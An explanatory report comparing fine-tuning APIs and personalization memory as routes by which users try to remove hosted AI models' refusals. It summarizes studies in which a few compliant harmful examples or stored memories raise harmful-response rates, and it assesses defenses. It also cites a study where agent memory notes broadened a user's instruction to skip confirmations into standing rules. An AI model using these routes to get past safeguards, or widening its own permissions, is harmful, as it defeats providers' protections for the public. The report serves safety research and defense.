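# Personalization pipelines and fine-tuning APIs as routes to removing model safeguards

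## The two routes and how to compare them

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send it text over the internet and get text back, but they don't have its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. This means they can't retrain ChatGPT or Claude on their own computers until it stops refusing requests, as they could with an open-weight model they had downloaded.

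Providers offer two ways to adapt a hosted model. A fine-tuning API is a paid service in which a customer uploads training examples and the provider returns a private, retrained model. A personalization pipeline is the part of a product that records a user's data or feedback and uses it to adapt the model to that user. Companies built both for legitimate reasons. For example, a support desk may want replies in its house style, and a vegetarian may not want to mention their diet in every chat. But both also give customers some influence over how the model behaves, which they could try to use to get help the model would otherwise refuse to give. How well this works depends partly on what produces the refusals.

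### Safeguards on a hosted model

A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Large providers combine several. In describing its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline work to detect and disrupt abuse. Anthropic's safeguards look much the same.

Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and this behavior is encoded in its weights along with abilities such as grammar and arithmetic.

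Filters are separate from the model. Most are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and responses during a conversation and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which describes the safeguards on one of the company's strongest models, explains that its cybersecurity classifiers are deliberately set to block many requests that are probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers instead.

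Providers can also act against accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) covers warnings, termination in severe cases, and defenses against fraudulent sign-ups. To monitor some risky uses, the company also summarizes individual interactions and searches the summaries for misuse that shows only in aggregate. A pattern of requests can therefore count against a user even when no single request triggered a filter.

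Much of this machinery lies outside the weights, as Anthropic's releases show. In June 2026 the company released the same underlying model as Fable 5, which has strong safeguards and is meant for general use, and as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is limited to a small group of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same split. When Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

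Changing a model's weights or context mainly threatens its trained refusals. Retraining can weaken them directly because they are encoded in the weights. New context leaves the weights unchanged but can weaken refusals indirectly, because whether the model refuses depends on everything in its input, including a stored note about who is asking. Neither change alters a separate classifier that screens the text or stops the provider from closing an account.

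Some safeguards that seem to stand outside the model depend partly on its weights. Anthropic can respond to a suspicious request by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, but this works only if the model follows them. OpenAI has added activation classifiers, which read the model's internal states, to its filters, and retraining shifts those states. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behavior for users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk, so the effect of the flag depends on the weights. Retraining could in principle weaken all of these safeguards, though this is inferred from their designs and not measured.

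Most of the research measures only the model's own behavior. Refusal loss is a drop in how often a model declines harmful requests after its weights or context change. The harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. Even if a model has a high rate in the laboratory, a product's filter may still block its harmful answers.

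### From an uploaded file to a private model

For a fine-tuning job, the customer first writes or collects example prompts, each with the answer the model should give, and uploads them as a file in the provider's format. The customer then chooses a base model and creates the job. The provider trains the model on the examples and keeps the result on its own servers, where the customer can call it but not download it. OpenAI's guide to its service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, lists evaluation by the customer as the last step. OpenAI is now winding that service down. Microsoft offers a similar service to Azure subscribers, who also deploy the finished model themselves. The provider has two natural points to intervene. Data screening checks the training examples before use, and a post-training check tests the changed model before the customer may use it.

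Four training ideas recur in both routes.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. For each example, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The model tends to pick up whatever the answers have in common.

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the other. A common loss is $-\log \sigma(\log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the model favors $y^+$ more strongly. OpenAI's fine-tuning API has a separate file format for preference pairs.

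A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which it usually learns to assign from preference pairs. Developers can then train the main model to produce high-scoring responses, typically by maximizing the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the score, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model before training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original, and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The original's refusals are part of its behavior, so the penalty should help to preserve them, though a reward that favors compliance pulls the other way.

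LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is an inexpensive way to fine-tune a model. Training leaves each large weight matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small correction, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 holds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. The provider can keep one copy of the model and attach a different correction, called an adapter, for each customer. Microsoft uses LoRA to fine-tune its customers' models.

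### Kinds of personalization

Personalization covers very different mechanisms, and whether it threatens refusals depends on which one a product uses. A useful notation comes from Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, a survey of the field. A system compresses what it has gathered about a user into a compact representation $U$: a structured profile, a written persona, or a set of preferences inferred from behavior. It also organizes the history of past conversations into a memory $M$. The response to a query $x$ is then

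$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(x, U, M)$$

This is stored-context personalization. The function LLM is the same for every user, and only the inputs differ. Removing $U$ and $M$ from the input returns the user to the standard model.

Learned-preference personalization trains something on one user's data. In the survey's notation the user gets their own weights,

$$\theta_u = \theta + \Delta\theta_u(U, M)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the shared weights and $\Delta\theta_u$ for the part that belongs to user $u$. Luo and colleagues point out that information about the user then becomes entangled with the weights and is harder to isolate or remove. How much a provider adds for each user varies enormously, and the three forms below differ in how much room they leave for one person to move the model.

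The lightest form learns a short vector of preference weights for each user. *CARD* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups users by writing style, trains one LoRA adapter for each group, and then learns a vector for each person, with 128 numbers in the version that worked best. The vector adjusts the scores of candidate next tokens while the model writes. This method falls between the two equations, because it trains on the user's data but leaves the shared weights unchanged. The vector can still have a large effect. On a test of writing news headlines in a given author's style, the full system scored 0.218 on a measure of word overlap with the author's real headlines. Without the vector it scored 0.148, barely above the 0.146 of a model with no personalization. The vector can only reorder tokens that the group's model already ranks near the top, so it cannot bring in one from far down the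 list.

An individual reward model scores responses by one person's preferences. The provider can use it to train a personal version of the main model, with a personal reward $r_u$ in place of $r$ in the objective above, or can have the main model write several drafts and then select the one with the highest score. Ordinary alignment training pools feedback from many people into a single reward, which Luo and colleagues criticize for marginalizing minority preferences. But pooling feedback from thousands of people also limits the effect of one person's wish for a more compliant assistant, and an individual reward model removes that protection because it reflects only that person's preferences.

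A per-user adapter is a LoRA correction trained on one user's data. It can be the same object as the private model that a fine-tuning customer gets, and the equation for $\theta_u$ describes both. Findings about fine-tuning therefore carry over fairly directly to per-user adapters, but hardly at all to stored memories. However, a fine-tuning customer writes the prompts and answers and decides when to train, whereas a personalization pipeline collects its data from ordinary use, on the provider's schedule.

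### What products use in late 2026

The mass-market products with public documentation use stored context, and ChatGPT is the largest of them. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of notes that the model saved during conversations, mostly at the user's request. A year later, OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past chats to build and update a picture of the user. In June 2026, it began rolling out a stronger version of memory built on this process, first to paying users in the United States. It had also cut the computing needed to serve free users about fivefold so that they could have it too.

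OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the current help page, lists the sources this memory can draw on: past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read a summary and correct it. This describes context for a shared model, not training for each user. The page also says that OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models for everyone, unless the account holder turns that setting off. That training changes $\theta$, not $\Delta\theta_u$, and one person's chats are a very small part of it. Outsiders cannot verify the whole mechanism, and OpenAI warns that the sources it displays under a response may not include every factor that shaped it.

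Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes notes on its users' preferences and feedback. Learning from feedback therefore doesn't have to involve training. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, which Meta published, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built agents that ask a clarifying question before acting, consult a memory of the user's preferences, and revise that memory when the user corrects them. The agents adapt quickly when preferences change, and each user has a separate, explicit memory.

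Weights trained for a single consumer remain mostly a research subject, in large part because of the expense. Luo and colleagues call a full copy of the model for each user prohibitive in computing and storage. Song and colleagues raise a milder objection to adapters, which become costly to maintain as users multiply and usually need new training for each added user. The design Song and colleagues propose tries to avoid these problems, and several of them work at TikTok, so industry has some interest too.

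Commercial adapters exist, but they aren't made for individual users. Apple lets developers train LoRA adapters for its system model, one for each app or use case. Engram, a start-up founded in 2025, trains models on the knowledge of a whole organization, according to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*. First Person Labs, the company in Hornstein's report, wants to make models more personal than note-taking allows, so the gap between research and consumer products may not last. For now, an ordinary user who tries the personalization route will almost always be using stored context.

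### The case and the yardsticks

The user considered here is an account holder who deliberately shapes their own data to unlock restricted behavior for themselves. That data is the uploaded file in a fine-tuning job, or the user's messages, profile entries and positive feedback in a personalized product.

This leaves out three related problems. The first is an outsider planting false records in the memory a product keeps for someone else, which makes the user the victim rather than the attacker. The second is a company accidentally weakening refusals by training on harmless data, although such accidents are useful evidence of how fragile refusals are. The third is a jailbreak typed into a single conversation, which changes neither the weights nor anything the product stores.

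It also leaves out cases in which personalization ought to change the answer. Luo and colleagues argue that safety depends on the user, since guidance on a medication dose may suit one person and endanger another. They cite a test across seven sensitive domains in which giving models the user's context raised safety scores by 43.2%. So a model that answers differently after learning about a user has not necessarily lost a safeguard. The concern here is requests that the provider means to restrict for an account whatever its holder says or uploads.

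The comparison uses six yardsticks:

- Strength and persistence: how far the harmful-response rate rises, and whether the change lasts beyond one conversation.
- Cost: what the user pays in money and effort.
- Identity: what the provider requires the user to prove about who they are.
- Data: how many examples or interactions the change takes, in what form, and whether the user or the model writes the answers.
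- Screening: whether the provider checks the data before use, the changed model before release, or only the conversations that follow.
- Visibility: what the developer can see of the attempt, both at the time and afterwards.

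## What a fine-tuning job does to refusals

A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's trained refusals. Developers use thousands or even millions of examples to teach a model to decline harmful requests, but in several experiments, fine-tuning on ten examples of compliance undid most of that training.

### Why a small file can undo safety training

Suppose a customer uploads $m$ prompts $x_i$, each with an answer $y_i$. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, that minimizes

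$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Every term in this sum concerns an uploaded answer. If those answers comply with harmful requests, training makes compliance more likely. Training also does nothing to stop the model from losing its refusals to requests that aren't in the file, because losing them doesn't increase the sum. Unlike the reward-based objective described earlier, this one has no penalty for drifting away from the original model.

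The provider does not normally repeat its safety training. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, in which the provider aligns the model once and then trains it on whatever each customer submits.

This explains why a model learns the uploaded answers, but not why it would start answering harmful requests that the file never mentions. A first-order calculation, which Nguyen and colleagues use in a more detailed form, helps here. Let $\ell_o$ be the loss on a compliant answer to one of those other requests. One training step on a batch of $B$ examples changes it by about

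$$\Delta \ell_o \approx -\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \nabla \ell_o \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ records how the loss on example $i$ responds to each weight. When two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on one answer makes the other more probable too. Compliant answers to different harmful requests presumably have similar gradients, because the same tendency to refuse stands in the way of all of them. Weakening that tendency makes them all more probable at once.

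By the same reasoning, training on math problems should leave refusals mostly unchanged, since a math solution has little in common with an answer to a harmful request. The measurements support this only sometimes.

### Refusal as a structure inside the model

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for the damage inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Earlier interpretability research had found that a few directions in this space control refusal. Asif and Amiri collect $k$ such directions, $b_1, \dots, b_k$, from the original model and define a refusal cone,

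$$C_0 = \left\{ \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j b_j \ :\ \alpha_j \ge 0 \right\}$$

A harmful prompt normally produces a hidden state with a large component along these directions, and the model refuses.

They then tracked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, through a training run without any protection. Over the run, the harmful-response rate rose from 7% to 41%. The similarity between the hidden states of harmful prompts and their projections onto the refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and the size of the projection fell by 32%. The refusal directions themselves drifted by 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the new directions are perpendicular to the old ones. The strongest direction also came to carry 53% of the remaining activation, up from 31%. The damage was greatest in the middle layers.

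A second experiment gives better evidence than this correlation that the displacement causes the refusal loss. Asif and Amiri added a penalty for moving hidden states along the refusal directions and increased it in stages. The harmful-response rate at the end of training fell with each increase, from 41% with no penalty to 7% with the strongest one, while the model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. If the penalty worked simply by preventing the model from learning, that score should have fallen more.

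The cone probably doesn't fully explain refusals, though. Asif and Amiri cite earlier work showing that perpendicular directions can still affect one another's function, so a change outside the cone might weaken refusals without changing the cone.

### The ten-example study of 2023

In the best-known demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid API and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own computers. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 other requests covering 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5, and the harmful-response rate is the share graded 5.

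They also trained on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. The table gives the harmful-response rate before and after training. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

| Training file | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
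| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example job on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's checks on training data at the time didn't stop it. On Llama, training on ten examples took only five weight updates. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training had made only fairly superficial changes to these models.

Several of the same researchers summarized the work for policymakers in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024). They stress that the retrained model answered requests about bombs and malware although they had never trained it on those tasks. They infer that fine-tuning added no new harmful behavior and mostly removed the restraint on what the model could already do. If so, the uploaded file doesn't need to contain the dangerous knowledge the customer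 wants. The researchers also argue that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is much closer in risk to an open model than the policy debate assumed.

Customers can't use the price or the 88.8% figure to predict what to expect today. Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing and expected that it might add protections, and OpenAI is now winding the service down.

Newer models are fragile in the same way as those two, at least among open ones. Asif and Amiri ran a ten-example test on five newer models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between 2 and 14 billion parameters. After ordinary LoRA training, the harmful-response rate was between 67.5% and 79% on each of three standard test sets, and the largest model did hardly better than the smallest. Nguyen and colleagues review later attacks on fine-tuning services, which have also produced models that answer requests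 they are supposed to refuse. These figures don't measure how much training it would take to remove the refusals from one of today's strongest hosted models, which are far larger and have had much more safety work.

### Refusal loss from harmless files

The lower half of the table is in some ways more troubling, because those customers would have done nothing wrong. One pass through Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate almost sixfold. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories, and Qi and colleagues suspect this reflects gaps in the original safety data. They suggest that the overall loss of safety may occur because the model forgets some of its safety training, or because training it to be more helpful pulls against training it to be harmless.

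Later results differ on how serious this is. Asif and Amiri trained Llama-3.1-8B on three benign datasets covering grade-school math, medical questions and general instructions. In each case the harmful-response rate afterward was between 33% and 40%. Nguyen and colleagues trained the older Llama-2-7B on 1,000 problems from the same math dataset, GSM8K, and measured a rate of only 2%.

The two groups used different models and different test requests. Nguyen and colleagues had also just put their model through 20 passes of safety training on nearly 5,000 examples, which may have made its refusals unusually strong. So fine-tuning on a harmless file can remove a large share of a model's refusals or almost none, and there is no good way yet to predict which.

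Fine-tuning on benign data removes refusals less effectively than fine-tuning on overtly harmful data. In both studies that tested the two kinds, the harmful data did roughly two to five times as much damage with far fewer examples.

### The situation that defenses are built for

Besides data screening and post-training checks, providers can try to make the training itself safer, so that even a bad file does limited damage. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals*, write the customer's data as a mixture,

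$$D_{\mathrm{user}} = (1-p)\,D_B + p\,D_H$$

where $D_B$ is benign task data, $D_H$ is harmful data, and $p$ is the harmful share, which the provider doesn't know. Nguyen and colleagues assume much the same. Some defenses change only the alignment stage, the safety training that the provider does once before any customer arrives. Others change how the provider trains on the customer's file, and a few do both. A useful defense has to keep the harmful-response rate low while still letting the model learn the customer's task.

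This setup fits a company whose data contains some bad examples, or a customer who wants a model that does its job and also answers harmful requests. It fits the user considered here less well, because somebody who only wants the refusals gone doesn't need a benign task. For that user, $p$ could be as high as 1, and most tests use much lower values.

The effect of a given share also depends on the size of the file. When Nguyen and colleagues held $p$ at 0.2 and increased the file from 500 to 2,500 examples, the harmful-response rate under Booster, an earlier defense, rose from under 2% to 44%.

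The simplest defense is to add the provider's own refusal examples to every customer's training file. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a file of 100 harmful examples. Adding 10 refusals reduced the fine-tuned model's harmful-response rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, and adding 100 reduced it to 23.0%, still well above the original model's 1.8%.

### Hardening the model in advance

A defense that acts only at the alignment stage is attractive to providers, because they pay for it once and can leave the fine-tuning service as it is. Akram and colleagues combine two earlier defenses of this kind. One is Booster, which makes the weights resist harmful updates. The other is Vaccine, which makes hidden states resist being pushed around. Each step of their safety training goes as follows:

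1. Compute the gradient on a batch of harmful examples, $g_h$.
2. Temporarily move the weights a small distance in the direction that harmful training would take them, compute the harmful gradient again there, $\tilde{g}_h$, and put the weights back.
3. Run the model on a batch of refusal examples while shifting its hidden states in the direction that hurts its refusals most. Compute the gradient under this disturbance, $g_s$.
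4. Update the weights using $g_s + \lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$.

The first part of the update trains the model to refuse even when something disturbs its hidden states. The second part moves the weights toward a region where a harmful step makes little progress, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second part.

Akram and colleagues then trained the hardened model, a Llama-2-7B, on 500 examples that were all harmful ($p = 1$). It had refused all ten of their test requests before this training, but refused only two afterwards and four in a repeat run with identical settings. With Booster alone the model refused five, and with Vaccine alone it refused three. The combined method produced the mildest text according to OpenAI's moderation tool, though, averaging 0.315 against about 0.4 for the other two.

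The test used ten prompts and one run per method, so these differences could easily be chance, as Akram and colleagues say. It also had no undefended model for comparison and did not measure task accuracy. But the results show clearly enough that fine-tuning on a wholly harmful file removed at least half of the model's refusals under every defense tested.

Other evidence casts doubt on both Vaccine and Booster. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) tested them on Qwen-3.5-4B, a much newer model from Alibaba, with half of each training file harmful. On all three tasks, the models with either defense ended up more harmful than the model with none. On movie-review classification, for example, the harmfulness rate was 69% with Vaccine, 67% with Booster and 55% with neither. Booster had done well on older models in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, so success on one generation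 of models may not carry over to the next.

### Reducing the influence of harmful examples

Antibody, the defense that Nguyen and colleagues propose, acts at both stages. At the alignment stage, it tries to put the model where harmful training has little to work with. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}$ be the average loss on compliant answers to harmful requests. Antibody measures

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sharp}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\| \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{harm}}(\phi)$$

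which is the largest drop in that loss that a small change in the weights could bring about. A large value means that a few steps of harmful training would go a long way. The provider trains the model to refuse while keeping this quantity small, so harmful examples start out with weak gradients. It also simulates a harmful update and trains the model to go on refusing after it.

At the fine-tuning stage, Antibody uses the model's own refusals to judge the customer's examples. For each uploaded answer $y_i$, it compares the model's probability of giving that answer with its probability of giving a stock refusal $y_r$:

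$$r_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The weight $w_i$ sets how much example $i$ counts in the update, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. When the request is harmful, a well-aligned model gives the refusal a higher probability than the harmful answer, so the example gets a low weight. As training goes on, the model gives the benign answers increasingly high probability, which widens the gap in weight between benign and harmful examples.

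Nguyen and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-2-7B with files of 1,000 examples, mixing harmful data into GSM8K math problems. They measured harmful responses on 699 requests.

| Harmful share $p$ | Harmful responses, no defense | Harmful responses, Antibody | Math accuracy, no defense | Math accuracy, Antibody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.05% | 0.95% | 12.23% | 15.83% |
| 0.05 | 10.68% | 1.14% | 11.83% | 14.57% |
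| 0.1 | 15.59% | 0.95% | 11.43% | 15.40% |
| 0.2 | 23.94% | 1.24% | 10.90% | 15.07% |
| 0.25 | 27.85% | 1.29% | 10.53% | 14.37% |

The defended model is safer and better at math. Results were similar on two other models at $p = 0.2$. Antibody reduced the harmful-response rate from 14.5% to 0.6% on Qwen-2-7B and from 32.1% to 0.9% on Google's Gemma-2-9B, and accuracy rose slightly on both.

The defense is weakest on general instruction-following, which is closer to what people use assistants for. On AlpacaEval, a set of varied everyday requests, 24% of the defended model's responses were still harmful, compared with 39% without a defense. An older method called Lisa, which alternates between the customer's data and safety data, lowered the rate to 11%. The longer AlpacaEval runs, 100 passes instead of 20, don't by themselves explain the failure, since the rate on math stayed below 10% even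 after 100 passes. Perhaps the weighting separates harmful examples from benign ones less reliably when the benign ones are so varied.

Antibody also begins to fail when the training step size is about ten times the default, although a provider that sets the step size itself can avoid this. Its one-time alignment took 5.8 hours instead of 1, and each customer's job took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

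The weights in each batch always add up to 1, so the second stage can only shift influence from some examples to others. If a file had no benign examples to shift influence to, the model would probably have to rely almost entirely on the first stage. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test any file with a harmful share above 0.25.

### Protecting the refusal directions

RefusalGuard, the defense that Asif and Amiri built on their account of refusal, acts only during fine-tuning. The provider first finds the refusal directions in its aligned model, at each of several layers. It then freezes the model's weights completely and trains small modules that edit the hidden states as the model runs, turning a state $h$ into $\tilde{h}$. The training loss is the usual one on the customer's answers plus a penalty,

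$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda \left\| P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde{h} - h) \right\|^2$$

averaged over the edited positions in the text and summed over the layers. $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ keeps only the part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions. An edit in any other direction costs nothing, so the model should still be able to learn the task.

In the ten-example tests on five models, RefusalGuard cut the harmful-response rate from 67.5–79% to 0.75–6.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was at most 2% on all three test sets, compared with 10.5–14.5% for the better of two earlier methods that also work on hidden states. The defense also helped when the training data was benign. After training on math problems with RefusalGuard, the same model gave harmful responses to at most 5% of requests, compared with up to 39% under LoRA, though its math accuracy was slightly lower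 (79.3% instead of 81.0%).

The gap in ability was wider after the harmful training. With RefusalGuard, Llama scored 67% on math, compared with 76% with LoRA, and lost around 6.5 points on each of the other two tests. Neither version learned any math from the ten harmful examples, so this looks like a loss of general ability rather than slower learning.

One of Asif and Amiri's safety results is hard to reconcile with the others. For Llama with RefusalGuard, between 21% and 33% of responses received the highest or nearly the highest rating for harmfulness, even though the model supposedly refused at least 98% of the same requests. A refusal shouldn't get such a rating. With LoRA, the share of harmful responses was roughly 70% by either measure. Judged by the harmfulness ratings, RefusalGuard prevented between half and about two-thirds of the most harmful responses, which is valuable but far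 from a complete defense.

The tests also cover only files of ten harmful examples and entirely benign files, not mixtures or larger harmful sets. Ten examples may be too few for the model to learn a way around the protected directions.

### What protection costs the honest customer

A provider could preserve every refusal by leaving the model unchanged, but it is harder to preserve them while improving the model on the customer's task. Entesari and Fazlyab run the most demanding test of this, with harmful examples making up 5% to 50% of the fine-tuning data.

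They argue that most defenses watch the wrong quantity. Keeping the average loss on safety examples low allows a model to get much worse on a few requests as long as it does fine on the rest. Their method instead limits how many safety examples may get noticeably worse. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the increase in loss on safety example $i$ since before the job, they require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta\ell_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

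with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, so at most 5% of the examples may exceed the threshold. In practice they use a smooth and somewhat stricter version of this limit. Whenever an ordinary training step would break it, the method makes the smallest correction that avoids doing so. This roughly doubles the time per step.

The defense worked well on movie reviews with Qwen-3.5-4B. As the harmful share rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the undefended model's harmful-response rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%, while the defended model's stayed between 31% and 34%, and accuracy was within about two points. These rates can't be compared with those for Antibody, because the classifier that Entesari and Fazlyab used flagged 43% of responses even before any training. The useful baseline is the same model after safety training but before the customer's job, when its harmful-response rate was 35%.

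The results were different on math. When half of the fine-tuning file was harmful, the undefended model reached 63.3% accuracy and a harmful-response rate of 63.7%. Their method held that rate to 36%, but accuracy was only 26.7%. Two other defenses were equally safe but left accuracy below 14%, lower than before fine-tuning. A fourth, SafeGrad, kept accuracy at 54.2% but had a harmful-response rate of 49.5%. No method they tested achieved both high accuracy and low harm. Nguyen and colleagues found no such conflict on the same dataset, where Antibody raised accuracy on all three of their models, but those models were older and only 20% of the data was harmful.

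## What stored memories and profiles do to refusals

Stored memories add text to the model's input that the user didn't type in the current conversation. They can't erase refusals the way a fine-tuning job can, but they can affect how a model responds. Researchers have measured the effect in several studies, most of them from 2026. Some found that the added text weakens refusals, and others found that it makes models safer or more cautious.

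### From a conversation to the model's input

To create a memory, a model or background process reads a conversation and writes down what may be useful later, and it can make mistakes at this step. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), Claude models did minor coding chores for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation, then wrote notes for future sessions. A judge rated 93.0% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said, usually because they turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule. A note is too broad if it covers any situation in which the original conversation doesn't justify the behavior.

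When a new request arrives, many agents search their memories for relevant ones. They represent the request and each memory as vectors, $q$ and $v_m$, and compute

$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\|q\|\,\|v_m\|}$$

The system adds the $k$ memories with the highest scores to the input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Similarity* that a memory can be similar to a request without being an appropriate basis for answering it. This matters for refusals because the memories most similar to a harmful request are also the most likely to seem to explain it.

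Consumer assistants often use a simpler method, inserting a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites extracted system prompts which suggest that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually do this. With either method, the model reads the memories and the request together as one text.

### How a harmless memory can excuse a harmful request

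In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the term "intent legitimation" for a failure in which the model infers a benign purpose from true, innocent facts about a user and then answers a request it would otherwise refuse. In their example, the user likes hiking, and the agent mistakes a dangerous request about fire for a question about campfires. This happens without anyone planting false information or putting a trick in the request.

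Probability helps to show where the reasoning goes wrong. Let $b$ mean that the user has a benign purpose and $h$ that the purpose is harmful. After reading the request $x$ and the memories $M$, the model should hold the odds

$$\frac{P(b \mid x, M)}{P(h \mid x, M)} = \frac{P(b \mid x)}{P(h \mid x)} \times \frac{P(M \mid x, b)}{P(M \mid x, h)}$$

The last factor is how many times as common such memories are among people who send this request for benign reasons as among people who send it for harmful ones. For a hobby like hiking it should be close to 1, since arsonists are probably about as likely to hike as anyone else. A model that treats a hiking memory as a sign of legitimate intent behaves as if the factor were large. If users can choose what their memories contain, the memories are even weaker evidence. For requests that a provider refuses whatever the purpose, the odds of benign intent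 shouldn't matter.

### What PS-Bench found

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure the effect. They took ten personas from a public collection of long, multi-session conversations about everyday life, and used five memory systems that each wrote and retrieved their own memories of every persona. The system added three memories to the input for each request. The 750 harmful requests cover eight categories: hate speech, self-harm, medical matters, financial matters, abuse, unethical behavior, sexual content and privacy. Each base model also answered the same requests with the same prompt template but no information about the user.

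An automatic classifier counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request's premise and gave details that could help someone act on it. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of 160 sampled responses. The table gives the average harmful-response rate across the eight categories.

| Base model | No memory | LDAgent | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 28.6% | 24.5% | 27.1% | 28.1% | 29.3% |
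| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 28.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 23.0% | 20.9% | 19.9% | 23.2% | 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 15.3% | 22.2% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 30.9% | 28.6% | 21.4% | 26.2% | 28.7% |

All 25 combinations of model and memory system gave harmful responses more often than the same model without memory. The relative increases ranged from 15.8%, for Mem0 on GPT-4o-mini, to 243.7%, for LDAgent on DeepSeek-V3.2, but these percentages depend heavily on the starting rate. The absolute increases ranged from 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points. Memory also removed much of the difference between models. Without it, GPT-4o-mini gave harmful responses more than twice as often as DeepSeek-V3.2, but with LDAgent, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave them slightly more often.

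Results vary widely between categories, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek's rate on self-harm requests was 1% without memory and between 20% and 40% with it. On abuse requests, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell slightly with four of the five systems. The requests also vary a lot in seriousness. The published samples include a rude question about a president and a request for help with cheating on taxes, and none of the eight categories is about weapons or hacking. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence of how a model with memory would handle the most dangerous requests.

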